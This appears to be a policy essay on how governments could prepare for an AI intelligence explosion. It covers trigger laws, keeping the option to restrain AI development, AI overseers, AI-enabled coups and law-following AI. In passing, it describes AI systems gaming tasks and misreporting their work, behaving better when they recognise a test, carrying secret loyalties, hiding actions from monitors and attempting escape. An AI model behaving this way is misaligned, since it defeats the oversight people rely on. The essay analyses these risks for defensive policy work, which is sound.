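Legislators can pass a law now that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends such if-then rules for AI. Legislators can debate the power at their normal speed, and developers can carry on as before until the event occurs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse) suggests agreeing on a trigger point that marks the start of an explosion, such as when AI systems have automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. Without an agreed trigger, each advance may look too modest to justify a response.

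It is hard to measure when AI is doing half the labour. By Anthropic's figures for mid-2026, AI wrote over 80% of approved code but did only 26% of research and development with just high-level supervision. A 50% trigger would have gone off on the first measure but not on the second. The law would have to name the measure and the people who take it, at least some of whom should not work for the developer. Several triggers would also be sensible. A low one could bring in resident inspectors, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and a higher one could let officials pause automated research.

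Legislators cannot foresee every definition they will need, so they can delegate some of them to an agency. Winter and Bullock illustrate this with SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its best reasoning system. An agency could have lowered the threshold much faster than the legislature could pass another bill.

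Delegation helps only if it covers the definitions that are likely to fail. The European Union's AI Act lets regulators update many details, but it fixes the "model" as the thing they regulate. Winter and Bullock note that it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one, and this would be much harder to decide for a system that changed every day. Agencies can also be slow. At the tenfold pace, 20 months' worth of progress would occur during a 60-day public consultation, but skipping the consultation would remove one of the few chances for outsiders to object.

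Standing powers should expire, partly because governments may abuse them. A fixed term alone is a poor way to decide when, because one year could bring ten years' worth of progress, and a rule that suited the systems of January might make no sense by June. Legislators could instead make a power lapse after a year or after training efficiency has doubled twice, whichever comes first. Two doublings take nine months at today's pace and would take about four weeks at ten times that pace, so the legislature would need a fast procedure for voting on renewal.

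Officials can also rehearse in war games, where they can spend days arguing over a choice that they might later have to make in an hour. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that if the government had had to decide within 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Chan and colleagues recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, and emergency plans for several kinds of crisis. Officials might learn a script and follow it in the wrong crisis, so the exercises should include false alarms and events that no plan covers.

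### How the option to restrain AI could disappear

Even a well-rehearsed power is useless if it no longer has anything to act on. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development before they decide to use that ability. Under the regime Barnett considers, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would make the compute limit ineffective. The paper lists fifteen developments that could make this much harder or impossible.

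| Group | What could happen | How reversible Barnett thinks it is |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production, or someone defeats the monitoring | Losing track is difficult to reverse; defeated monitoring is reversible |
| Training limits | Developers spread training over many small sites, algorithms improve, new methods need less training compute, or restrictions on research fail | Better algorithms and new methods are almost impossible to reverse; the other two are difficult |
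| Dangerous models | A developer trains one, its weights get out, or one spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, companies gain influence, states refuse inspection, nobody will enforce the rules, or relations between powers change | Dependence and changed relations are difficult to reverse; the other three are reversible |

The five developments in the least reversible category all involve ideas or software. Once researchers learn a better training method, a government cannot take that knowledge back, though it might recover smuggled chips.

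Barnett defines a dangerous model broadly, to include any system that could substantially help to build a catastrophically harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. The point of no return could therefore be the end of a training run, before anyone outside the company has heard of the model.

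Deleting the model would not undo this, because the developer could not prove to a rival state that it had deleted every copy. Training normally puts copies on many machines and saves many earlier versions. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

The developments also make one another worse. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips and a government has lost track of 1,000. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The missing chips would be enough after a little over four years at the low end of that range, and after just over a year at the high end. If research then sped up tenfold, those times would fall to about five months and six weeks.

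A government could pass the point of no return without noticing, partly because nobody knows how many missing chips are too many. Developers also cannot say exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, and no test reliably shows whether a system could drive dangerous AI research by itself. Barnett concludes that governments should act early rather than wait for a clearer signal. Governments also cannot be sure that they still have time, so the best early measures are those that would be worth having even if full restraint were already impossible.

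### Whether the option is cheap to keep

Barnett recommends five measures: tracking AI chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor what chips are doing, monitoring AI capabilities, and diplomacy, especially between the United States and China. Barnett says these measures would let governments restrain AI later at relatively small cost today, but gives no figures.

Some of these preparations are clearly cheap. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Diplomacy costs little money, and research into monitoring data centres would cost far less than the data centres themselves.

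The hardware measures have greater drawbacks. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them use large cloud companies instead. A university that wanted its own chips would have to rent them, perhaps from a company whose products it was studying. New chips would work only if their location could be verified, so a fault in the verification system could disable them. Export controls on chip-making equipment reduce manufacturers' sales and give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain, which would eventually undo the concentration that Barnett wants to preserve. They could also make the diplomacy harder.

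A bigger problem is that the five measures do little about the least reversible dangers. None of them slows algorithmic progress or stops a developer from training a system that automates AI research. Barnett warns that a regime that permits any system that is catastrophically dangerous, in the broad sense, may fail to preserve the option of restraint. To be confident of preserving it, a government might have to halt some of the most valuable AI research now. The recommended measures may be fairly undemanding, but they would achieve only part of what Barnett wants.

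Winter and Bullock propose a similar list, though their politics are very different. They oppose a ban or strict licensing today, and want governments to regulate lightly while spending almost without limit on information, testing, security and staff. LawAI, the institute that Winter directs, presents their essay as a case for policies that increase safety without significantly harming innovation, though taxpayers would have to pay for them. Winter and Bullock argue that the stakes are so high that even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is worth paying for. That reasoning would justify almost any expense, so it doesn't help a finance minister choose between funding inspectors and funding chip monitors.

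They also leave out wider emergency powers, which a government could turn against its opponents. But a government that had only good information would have to ask for authority after a warning came, and they note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A shutdown power that could be used only under strict conditions, set in advance, would let the government act without waiting for new authority, though it would bring back some of the danger they want to avoid.

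Sceptics doubt that a government could use the option it had worked to keep. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) repeats the project's earlier argument that an effective moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply, and that some do not want to pause. The claim that all of them must comply seems too strong while a handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips, because a firm that cannot get chips cannot train a frontier model. It becomes more convincing as chips spread, which is Barnett's reason for acting soon.

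Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in multiple countries, agreed to stop on the same terms. Checking that they had stopped would require monitoring that was already in place.

### What could wait for superintelligent advisers

Preparation takes money and officials' time, and some of it may be unnecessary. One argument is that people should work on alignment now and leave everything else until later, because a badly misaligned superintelligence would take over whatever other preparations had been made, and an aligned one could solve the remaining problems better than today's officials can.

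MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, there is limited value in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it much faster. They think that waiting is a mistake under certain conditions:

- **The challenge comes early.** People might use moderately capable AI to seize power before a superintelligence exists that could advise anyone on how to stop them.
- **The opportunity closes.** The United States and China might agree now that whichever of them wins the race will share the benefits, because a guaranteed 20% is worth more to each than a 20% chance of everything. Once one has won, it has no reason to sign.
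- **The work has long time lags.** Good advice doesn't necessarily make a treaty much quicker to negotiate or an official much quicker to train.
- **Early choices set precedents.** The last significant international agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years, effectively unchanged.

Inspection meets all four conditions. A government needs it to find out that an explosion has begun. Hiring experts and setting up secure ways to test models and share the results can take years. Inspectors also need measurements from before the explosion, which they can't take afterwards. METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only because there were earlier scores to compare with. And developers are likely to regard whatever access they grant first as normal. Much of the method can wait. An aligned superintelligence could design better tests than today's inspectors and read far more of the records,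 if someone had already secured the right to see them.

The case for waiting is weakest for shutdown powers, because it assumes that the superintelligence is aligned, and a government most needs to shut down one that is not. Officials could not trust advice from that system, or from a copy of it, on whether to switch it off. Locks built into chips take years to spread, and Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. The legal power, the hardware and the backups for essential services must therefore be in place beforehand. An aligned adviser could later help officials write more precise orders that stop one dangerous activity and leave the rest of the system running.

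Some rules for AI-run institutions, in which AI systems do most of the work and make many of the decisions, must exist beforehand, but others can wait. For example, legislatures don't need to decide now how an automated tax office should hear appeals. They would probably write better rules later, with good AI advisers and some experience of such an office.

Rules for AI in institutions that use force or watch people cannot be left to later. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* expects governments to use frontier AI in the military, intelligence, surveillance and law enforcement, where existing checks are weak. Once AI systems replace staff, nobody will be left to refuse an unlawful order or carry it out slowly. The rules on who may instruct these systems, and which orders they must refuse, have to be in place before the staff leave. MacAskill and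 Moorhouse give the example of a system instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president. Someone has to decide in advance how sure the system must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest, contrary to Barnett's advice, that bringing an intelligence explosion forward could make it gentler, since faster algorithmic progress now would leave less room for a sudden jump later. Barnett counts that progress among the hardest things to reverse, because it lets people do more with unmonitored chips. A government has some reason to prefer an early start if it expects to adapt to the explosion, but not if it wants to be able to stop it. Since it cannot yet know which it will want, speeding up would be unwise.

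### Using AI to oversee AI

Leaving work to AI advisers also assumes that officials will have good ones and know how to use them. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) found that the American government was falling behind companies. Private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. Causes included a shortage of technical staff, slow purchasing, old computers and little reward for officials who try something new. The same delay does more damage as AI progress speeds up. An agency using year-old models is now one year of progress behind, but at the tenfold pace it would be behind by ten years of progress at today's rate.

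Federal use of AI has grown quickly since then. Brookings counted more than 3,600 uses across 41 agencies in 2025, 69% more than in 2024, though part of the increase probably comes from clearer reporting instructions. Of the projects whose stage was reported, nearly 60% were trials or had not yet started. Over 85% of the high-impact uses already running lacked some of the required information about risk management. The government had posted only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise since the start of 2025. Few of the reported uses involve overseeing AI developers, so the total is weak evidence that the government could oversee them.

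Vaintrob warns that agencies that adopt AI slowly now are more likely to rush to adopt it in a crisis, with little time for testing. Outsiders could prepare emergency teams of AI experts for the government to borrow. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The AI Adoption Gap* objects that officials would still have to approve and buy whatever outsiders had prepared, and then train staff to use it. If that took three months, two and a half years' worth of progress would happen in the meantime at the tenfold pace. Agencies could do most of this work beforehand by giving the experts security clearances, approving their tools and using both in the rehearsals.

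The government may get these tools from a company it is supposed to oversee. Contractors helped build 72% of the fully deployed federal AI uses for which agencies gave details. In June 2026, Anthropic reportedly had half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to work on offensive cyber operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The NSA's director also decides which models the new federal tests cover. An agency will find it harder to be strict with a company whose engineers it needs, though none of this shows that Anthropic received special treatment.

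A regulator could also disable its own tools by accident. The Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models that June. An inspectorate that relied on one of them to read developers' logs would have lost it just as the dispute began. It could avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, where no supplier could alter or withdraw it. But Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap stayed the same while research sped up tenfold, the inspectorate's model would be behind the systems it was checking by more than three years of progress at today's pace.

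Independence from the supplier would not make the overseeing system trustworthy. Chan and colleagues say that reliable oversight by AI is an unsolved problem and that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. They also note that today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. An overseer that did the same could miss faults while appearing to search for them.

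Officials could test an overseer by planting known faults in its ordinary work. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such faults, they would need it to find about 300 in a row. They would have to repeat the test with every new version, and the faults would have to look real, because a model that recognised the test might perform better than usual. Even a perfect score would cover only the kinds of fault that officials had thought to plant.

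These limits suggest giving AI overseers work that people can check. An inspector can look at a log entry that a system flags as suspicious, but has to trust the system's report that a million entries are harmless. An AI overseer should therefore be able to raise an alarm by itself, but its failure to find a problem should not be enough to let a developer proceed.

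## Keeping the government's own power in check

In a government, an AI overseer usually takes its instructions from a small number of officials. Every power that would let them control superintelligence could also let them use it without the public's consent. An official who reads one developer's records can pass its secrets to another, and one who can refuse a licence or order a shutdown can ruin a company that has displeased the president. Whoever directs a state-run project controls the system itself.

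*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a government can gain control at the people's expense. Voters restrain a government by threatening to remove it, but it can restrain them in turn by limiting what they may say. AI could help both sides, though the government may have much better access to it. Chan and colleagues think checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre everyone else, and an intelligence explosion could give someone that ability.

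### How a few people could seize power

A leader who wants to take or keep power illegally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI systems could replace the people whose refusal to cooperate has limited rulers. Leaders could make those systems loyal to one person, either openly or secretly, in a way that ordinary tests do not reveal. A few people might also have exclusive access to the best systems, and could use them to plan, persuade and hack.

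Replacing staff with AI makes it less likely that someone will expose an illegal order, even if some people stay. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) says that a Pentagon programme for analysing video lets 20 people with AI do what once required 2,000. If each person had an independent 0.1% chance of exposing an illegal order, the chance that at least one would do so would be 86% with 2,000 people and 2% with 20.

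The danger can build gradually, without a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research showing that elected leaders who expand their powers step by step now erode democracies more often than coups do. Each step may be legal, or close enough to legal that nobody stops it.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* adds that the plotters would be taking a large risk, because they would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily have people supervise those systems at the same time. A misaligned system might then keep the power it had seized. This gives a sensible leader good reason not to try, but a desperate or overconfident one might try anyway, and everyone else would bear the risk too.

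Different safeguards would block different steps:

| Step | What could block it |
|---|---|
| Replace the people who might refuse | AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and human staff in some of the jobs that use force |
| Make the systems loyal to one person | Published instructions, and several keys for changing them |
| Hide that loyalty | Tests by an independent AI safety institute |
| Keep the best systems for a few people | Equal tools for legislators and courts |
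| Act before anyone can object | Court review before irreversible actions |
| Keep the new powers afterwards | Expiry dates that only somebody else can extend |

### Why AI favours the executive

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) sets out a research agenda for the United States, starting from the hypothesis that presidents and prime ministers have more to gain from AI than legislatures and courts do. The executive runs more programmes in which it can use AI, and it can act as one body, whereas Congress has hundreds of members who disagree.

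AI would probably weaken several informal checks on government power. The threat of prosecution by a later government deters human staff from obeying illegal orders, but by default it would not deter an AI system. Human staff also leak evidence of wrongdoing, as conscientious employees did when they exposed the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison, but developers would build government AI to keep secrets. AI can finish an operation before a court has time to forbid it, and it could hack a rival politician without revealing which agency sent it.

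Harry Truman joked that his successor, General Eisenhower, would give orders as president and "nothing will happen". Rozenshtein thinks AI could end that frustration. A model trained on a president's speeches and decisions could check every government memo against the president's likely wishes, even on subjects the president had never considered.

Using AI to implement government orders faster would have some democratic benefits, because voters elect a president to carry out a programme and civil servants sometimes obstruct it for bad reasons. But delay also gives courts and journalists time to find out what the government is doing. A government could use AI to speed up pension payments without also speeding up arrests.

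### AI that refuses illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government be legally required to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and to refuse any order to break them. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would get their boss into trouble.

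In one example, a prisoner will lose some eyesight without daily medicine, and a warden who wants to punish the prisoner forges a doctor's note to stop the treatment. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI would not be a "person" under that law, the state might be immune from suit, and the medical staff believed the note.

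Refusing to act illegally therefore matters more for government AI than for most private AI. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few of the more than 40 scholars at the workshop disputed that liability would deter government AI less than it deters human officials.

An AI agent could interpret the law using its own judgement, but it might reach a bizarre conclusion and act on it in thousands of offices at once. It could instead predict what a court would decide, which leaves the final decision to human judges. *Law-Following AI* points out that many rules that bind the executive are unlikely ever to reach a court, so the agent would have little basis for predicting how a court would rule on them. The prediction would also have to exclude improper influences. An agent should not conclude that an act is legal because it could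 hide the evidence or persuade the president to grant a pardon.

A further difficulty is that American presidents can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through a Justice Department office. If AI agents had to accept these interpretations, a president could make an illegal order acceptable to them with a memo. If Congress let agents reject them, it might intrude on the president's constitutional authority. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether agents should have to accept them, which is the most important question if the government might abuse AI.

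A single judge should not be able to change the law for every government agent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputed orders to a panel of district court judges chosen at random from around the country. Congress already requires three-judge panels for certain election cases.

An emergency may not leave time for a panel. Suppose an AI agent refuses an official's order to disconnect a data centre because it thinks a court would find the order illegal. The official could still have a person do it. That person would know the order was disputed and might have to answer in court for carrying it out, which restores the check that automation removed. This works only if the government keeps enough people who know how to do the job.

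The number of disputes also has to stay manageable. If government agents made a million decisions a day and 0.1% of them were wrongful refusals, they would block 1,000 lawful actions daily, far more than any panel could hear. This is a reason to apply the strictest duty only to a short list of serious matters, such as using force, interfering with elections and disobeying a court. For lesser matters, such as a doubtful parking regulation, agents could ask a supervisor, as clerks do now.

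A law-following AI agent is only as good a safeguard as the law. It would carry out an unjust statute, and a ruler who controls the legislature can change the law before giving the AI an order it would otherwise refuse. It might also enforce laws too thoroughly. Rozenshtein argues that Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor offences, so an AI that pursued every offence would punish people more than Congress intended.

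AI may also influence the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) reports that some American federal judges already use AI to research cases and draft opinions. If one company's model drafted the statute, advised the judge and carried out the order, a hidden loyalty in that model could affect all three.

### Keys, courts and expiry dates

A government could require several officials to approve a critical order, such as using AI-controlled force at home or changing whom a system obeys. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing control this way is useful only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. Suppose an order needs approval from three of five officials. If the president can dismiss three of them and name their replacements, the president can effectively approve the order alone. The officials should owe their jobs to different institutions, and they should not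 all take advice from the same AI system.

**Court review.** Judges can review a government action before or after it happens. Review beforehand suits irreversible actions, but the government may have to shut down an AI system before a judge has time to review the decision. American surveillance law offers a model. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise foreign intelligence surveillance immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days.

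Some actions are too fast for either kind of review to stop. Rozenshtein imagines a military AI that detects a foreign intrusion at 3:47 a.m. and disables the attacker's networks within three minutes. The president hears about it at breakfast, and Congress learns of it from the news. Judges and legislators could usefully review only the standing rules that allow such an operation, and they would have to do so before it happens.

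Judges may also be reluctant to intervene. American courts have usually deferred to presidents who invoke national security, with exceptions such as the 1952 ruling against President Truman's seizure of steel mills. A statute could help by specifying what the government must prove, so that merely claiming an emergency would not be enough.

Legislators cannot effectively question an AI system they do not understand. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether government AI could send real-time updates to congressional committees, comply automatically with subpoenas and court orders, or report abuses to Congress on its own. They also ask whether a separate AI could audit the government's system without revealing secrets. These are still research questions, and automatic reports could help foreign spies if intercepted.

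Congress and the courts could have their own copies of the AI models that the executive uses, running on computers that the executive cannot switch off. Old versions would be of little use during an intelligence explosion, so the law would have to guarantee access to the current ones. Access would not guarantee that Congress used the models to check the executive, since members of the president's party may prefer not to know what an audit would find.

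**Published instructions.** Citizens should be able to read whom a government AI system obeys and which orders it must refuse, even if its targets and methods stay secret. Anthropic publishes such instructions for Claude. According to the text quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), one of the most catastrophic outcomes would be a group of people using AI to seize power illegitimately, and that group could include Anthropic and its employees.

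An independent AI safety institute would have to check the system against the published text, and would need the weights and training records to look for a hidden loyalty. CAISSI's staff are reportedly moving towards the White House, which would leave it poorly placed to test the president's systems. Rozenshtein suggests a separate inspector general for AI with access to classified systems, but warns that agencies can capture their inspectors too.

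**Expiry dates.** The United States had more than 40 national emergencies in effect in late 2025. Under a 1976 law, each expires after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents routinely do. Congress can pass a resolution to end one, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019.

An expiry date does little if the person who holds the power can extend it. Rozenshtein suggests limiting emergency declarations to 30 or 60 days without renewal, but admits that a president could veto this limit. The best time to pass it may be just before an unpredictable election, when each party has reason to fear a president from the other.

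### A government with a favourite

Suppose a government approves one company's applications in 10 days and makes its competitors wait 60. At today's pace of AI research, the extra 50 days would set each competitor back by less than two months of progress. If research sped up tenfold, the same delay would set them back by as much progress as now takes about 16 months, and the favoured company might never lose its lead.

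Several of the safeguards would not help here. No official gives an order drastic enough to need three keyholders' approval, and no single delay is illegal, so a law-following agent could process the paperwork without objecting. A court could examine the pattern of delays, but probably not before the favourite was far ahead.

Publishing the waiting times would make the pattern visible sooner. If five companies applied in each of four rounds and the order were random, the chance of the same company coming first every time would be less than 1%. The government might answer that the favourite had the safest models. An independent institute could check this by giving every model the same tests and sending the results to the licensor without the companies' names. Experts might still recognise a model from its answers, so the institute should publish the results after each decision.

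A stronger remedy would stop a favoured applicant from moving to the next stage until comparable applicants had received an answer. Officials who delayed the others would then delay the favoured applicant too. This is safer than automatically approving applications when a decision is overdue, because every model would still be examined. The rule should cover only applications the institute has accepted as complete, because a competitor might otherwise file a hopeless one just to delay everyone else.

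Officials can also favour a company in ways that don't involve licensing, for instance by giving it scarce compute or a large defence contract. So other developers and the legislature need to see those decisions too.

### A shutdown order that never ends

The AI Kill Switch Act gives a company 60 days to challenge an emergency order in court, but the order never expires. Suppose the government switches off a company's main system because the system hid an action from its monitor. The company repairs the fault on day 70, after the deadline for a court challenge, and asks to restart. Officials don't dispute the repair, but they leave the order in place.

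It is too late for the company to challenge the original order. It could sue over the delay instead, but its customers will leave during the case. Outsiders can't tell whether the officials are delaying out of caution, since nobody will blame them for a system that stays off, or to punish the company because its owner supported the president's opponent.

It would be better if the order lapsed after seven days unless a judge extended it, and after 60 days unless the legislature did. The government would have to show each time that the danger remained, and the institute would report on any repair. After an extension, the company could ask for another hearing whenever it had new evidence.

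A deadlocked legislature might, however, let an order lapse while the system is still unsafe. When an order runs out, the company should therefore be allowed only a limited restart, in an isolated environment with inspectors present, until the institute has finished its tests. Even that would be reckless for a superintelligence that had tried to escape. The law could then require the system to stay off and the government to pay the company for its losses. This would give officials a financial reason to finish their review and the company less reason to pretend that the system was safe.

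### Which danger is greater

Some people fear a powerful state more than uncontrolled AI. Unlike AI companies, states have armies and prisons, and emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. Rozenshtein expects surveillance set up during an AI attack to remain afterward and serve as the base for the next expansion. He also argues that today's AI is enough for much of this, or soon will be. On this view, a government that gains control over superintelligence to prevent a catastrophe could cause one itself.

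Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, argue in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology. Governments banned chemical weapons and restricted nuclear ones without creating totalitarian states. They think an AI ban would greatly affect the AI industry but add little to state power. The ban would also forbid governments from building superintelligence themselves.

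That last condition makes their reply fairly strong, because a ruler cannot use a superintelligence that nobody has built. But the reply works only for a ban. A government that licenses or owns superintelligence gets the power that critics fear, and the comparison with chemical weapons treaties doesn't change that.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a ban need not be invasive as long as frontier AI requires huge numbers of specialised chips. They concede that a laptop might be enough in ten years, so their argument supports an early ban much better than a late one. And a ban on superintelligence would not stop a government from misusing the AI that already exists.

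Weak government control could also leave power concentrated. Three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, according to figures cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. An intelligence explosion inside one of them could leave voters, customers and courts unable to restrain its executives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can contest decisions and hold someone accountable.

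Which danger is greater depends partly on the country. A state with independent courts and real elections has something to lose by taking on these powers, but it also has some means of restraining itself, which a dictatorship lacks. It also depends on the power. Officials can abuse a power to stop AI systems, as the two cases above show, but a power to command those systems would also give them a tireless workforce that obeys them. A worried legislature could reasonably grant the first power early and demand much stronger safeguards before letting the executive command the most capable systems.

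### Spreading power

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. A leader who seized the data centres in one country would still face others with similar systems. Chan and colleagues also think the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power.

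Wide access to advanced AI can help keep a government in check, but it also means more people could misuse the systems or steal them. If a model can help design a biological weapon, giving it to everyone is a poor way to limit a president's power. A government could instead give full access to courts, legislators, opposition parties and allied safety institutes, and offer the public a version without the most dangerous abilities. The public would then depend on those institutions not to collude.

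*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and enterprises. It does so because of what the systems do, whether or not they are conscious or have rights. The four actors would check one another across five kinds of power: economic power, control of information, influence over public opinion, recognised authority and physical force. Policymakers would watch for any actor gaining too much of one kind and set thresholds for stepping in.

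A government that uses AI surveillance in a crisis gains power over its people that can "calcify into permanent authority". Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recommend that emergency AI systems shut down automatically on a fixed date, that independent boards be able to withdraw permission for them, and that the government report publicly on how it uses them. Their recommendations are for liberal democracies with market economies, and they do not claim that the scheme would work elsewhere.

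The idea of AI as a check on the state is less convincing. Its proponents cite examples that include AI moving faster than regulation and undermining a government's legitimacy with misinformation, which are harms most people would want to prevent. They also recognise that AI has no legitimacy of its own, only what people lend it by relying on its judgement. When a British system wrongly flagged about 200,000 benefit claims as possible fraud, the system could not explain itself, apologise or promise to reform.

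An AI system strong enough to restrain a government by force would also be strong enough to replace it, so it is safer to let AI refuse illegal orders but take no further action against the government.
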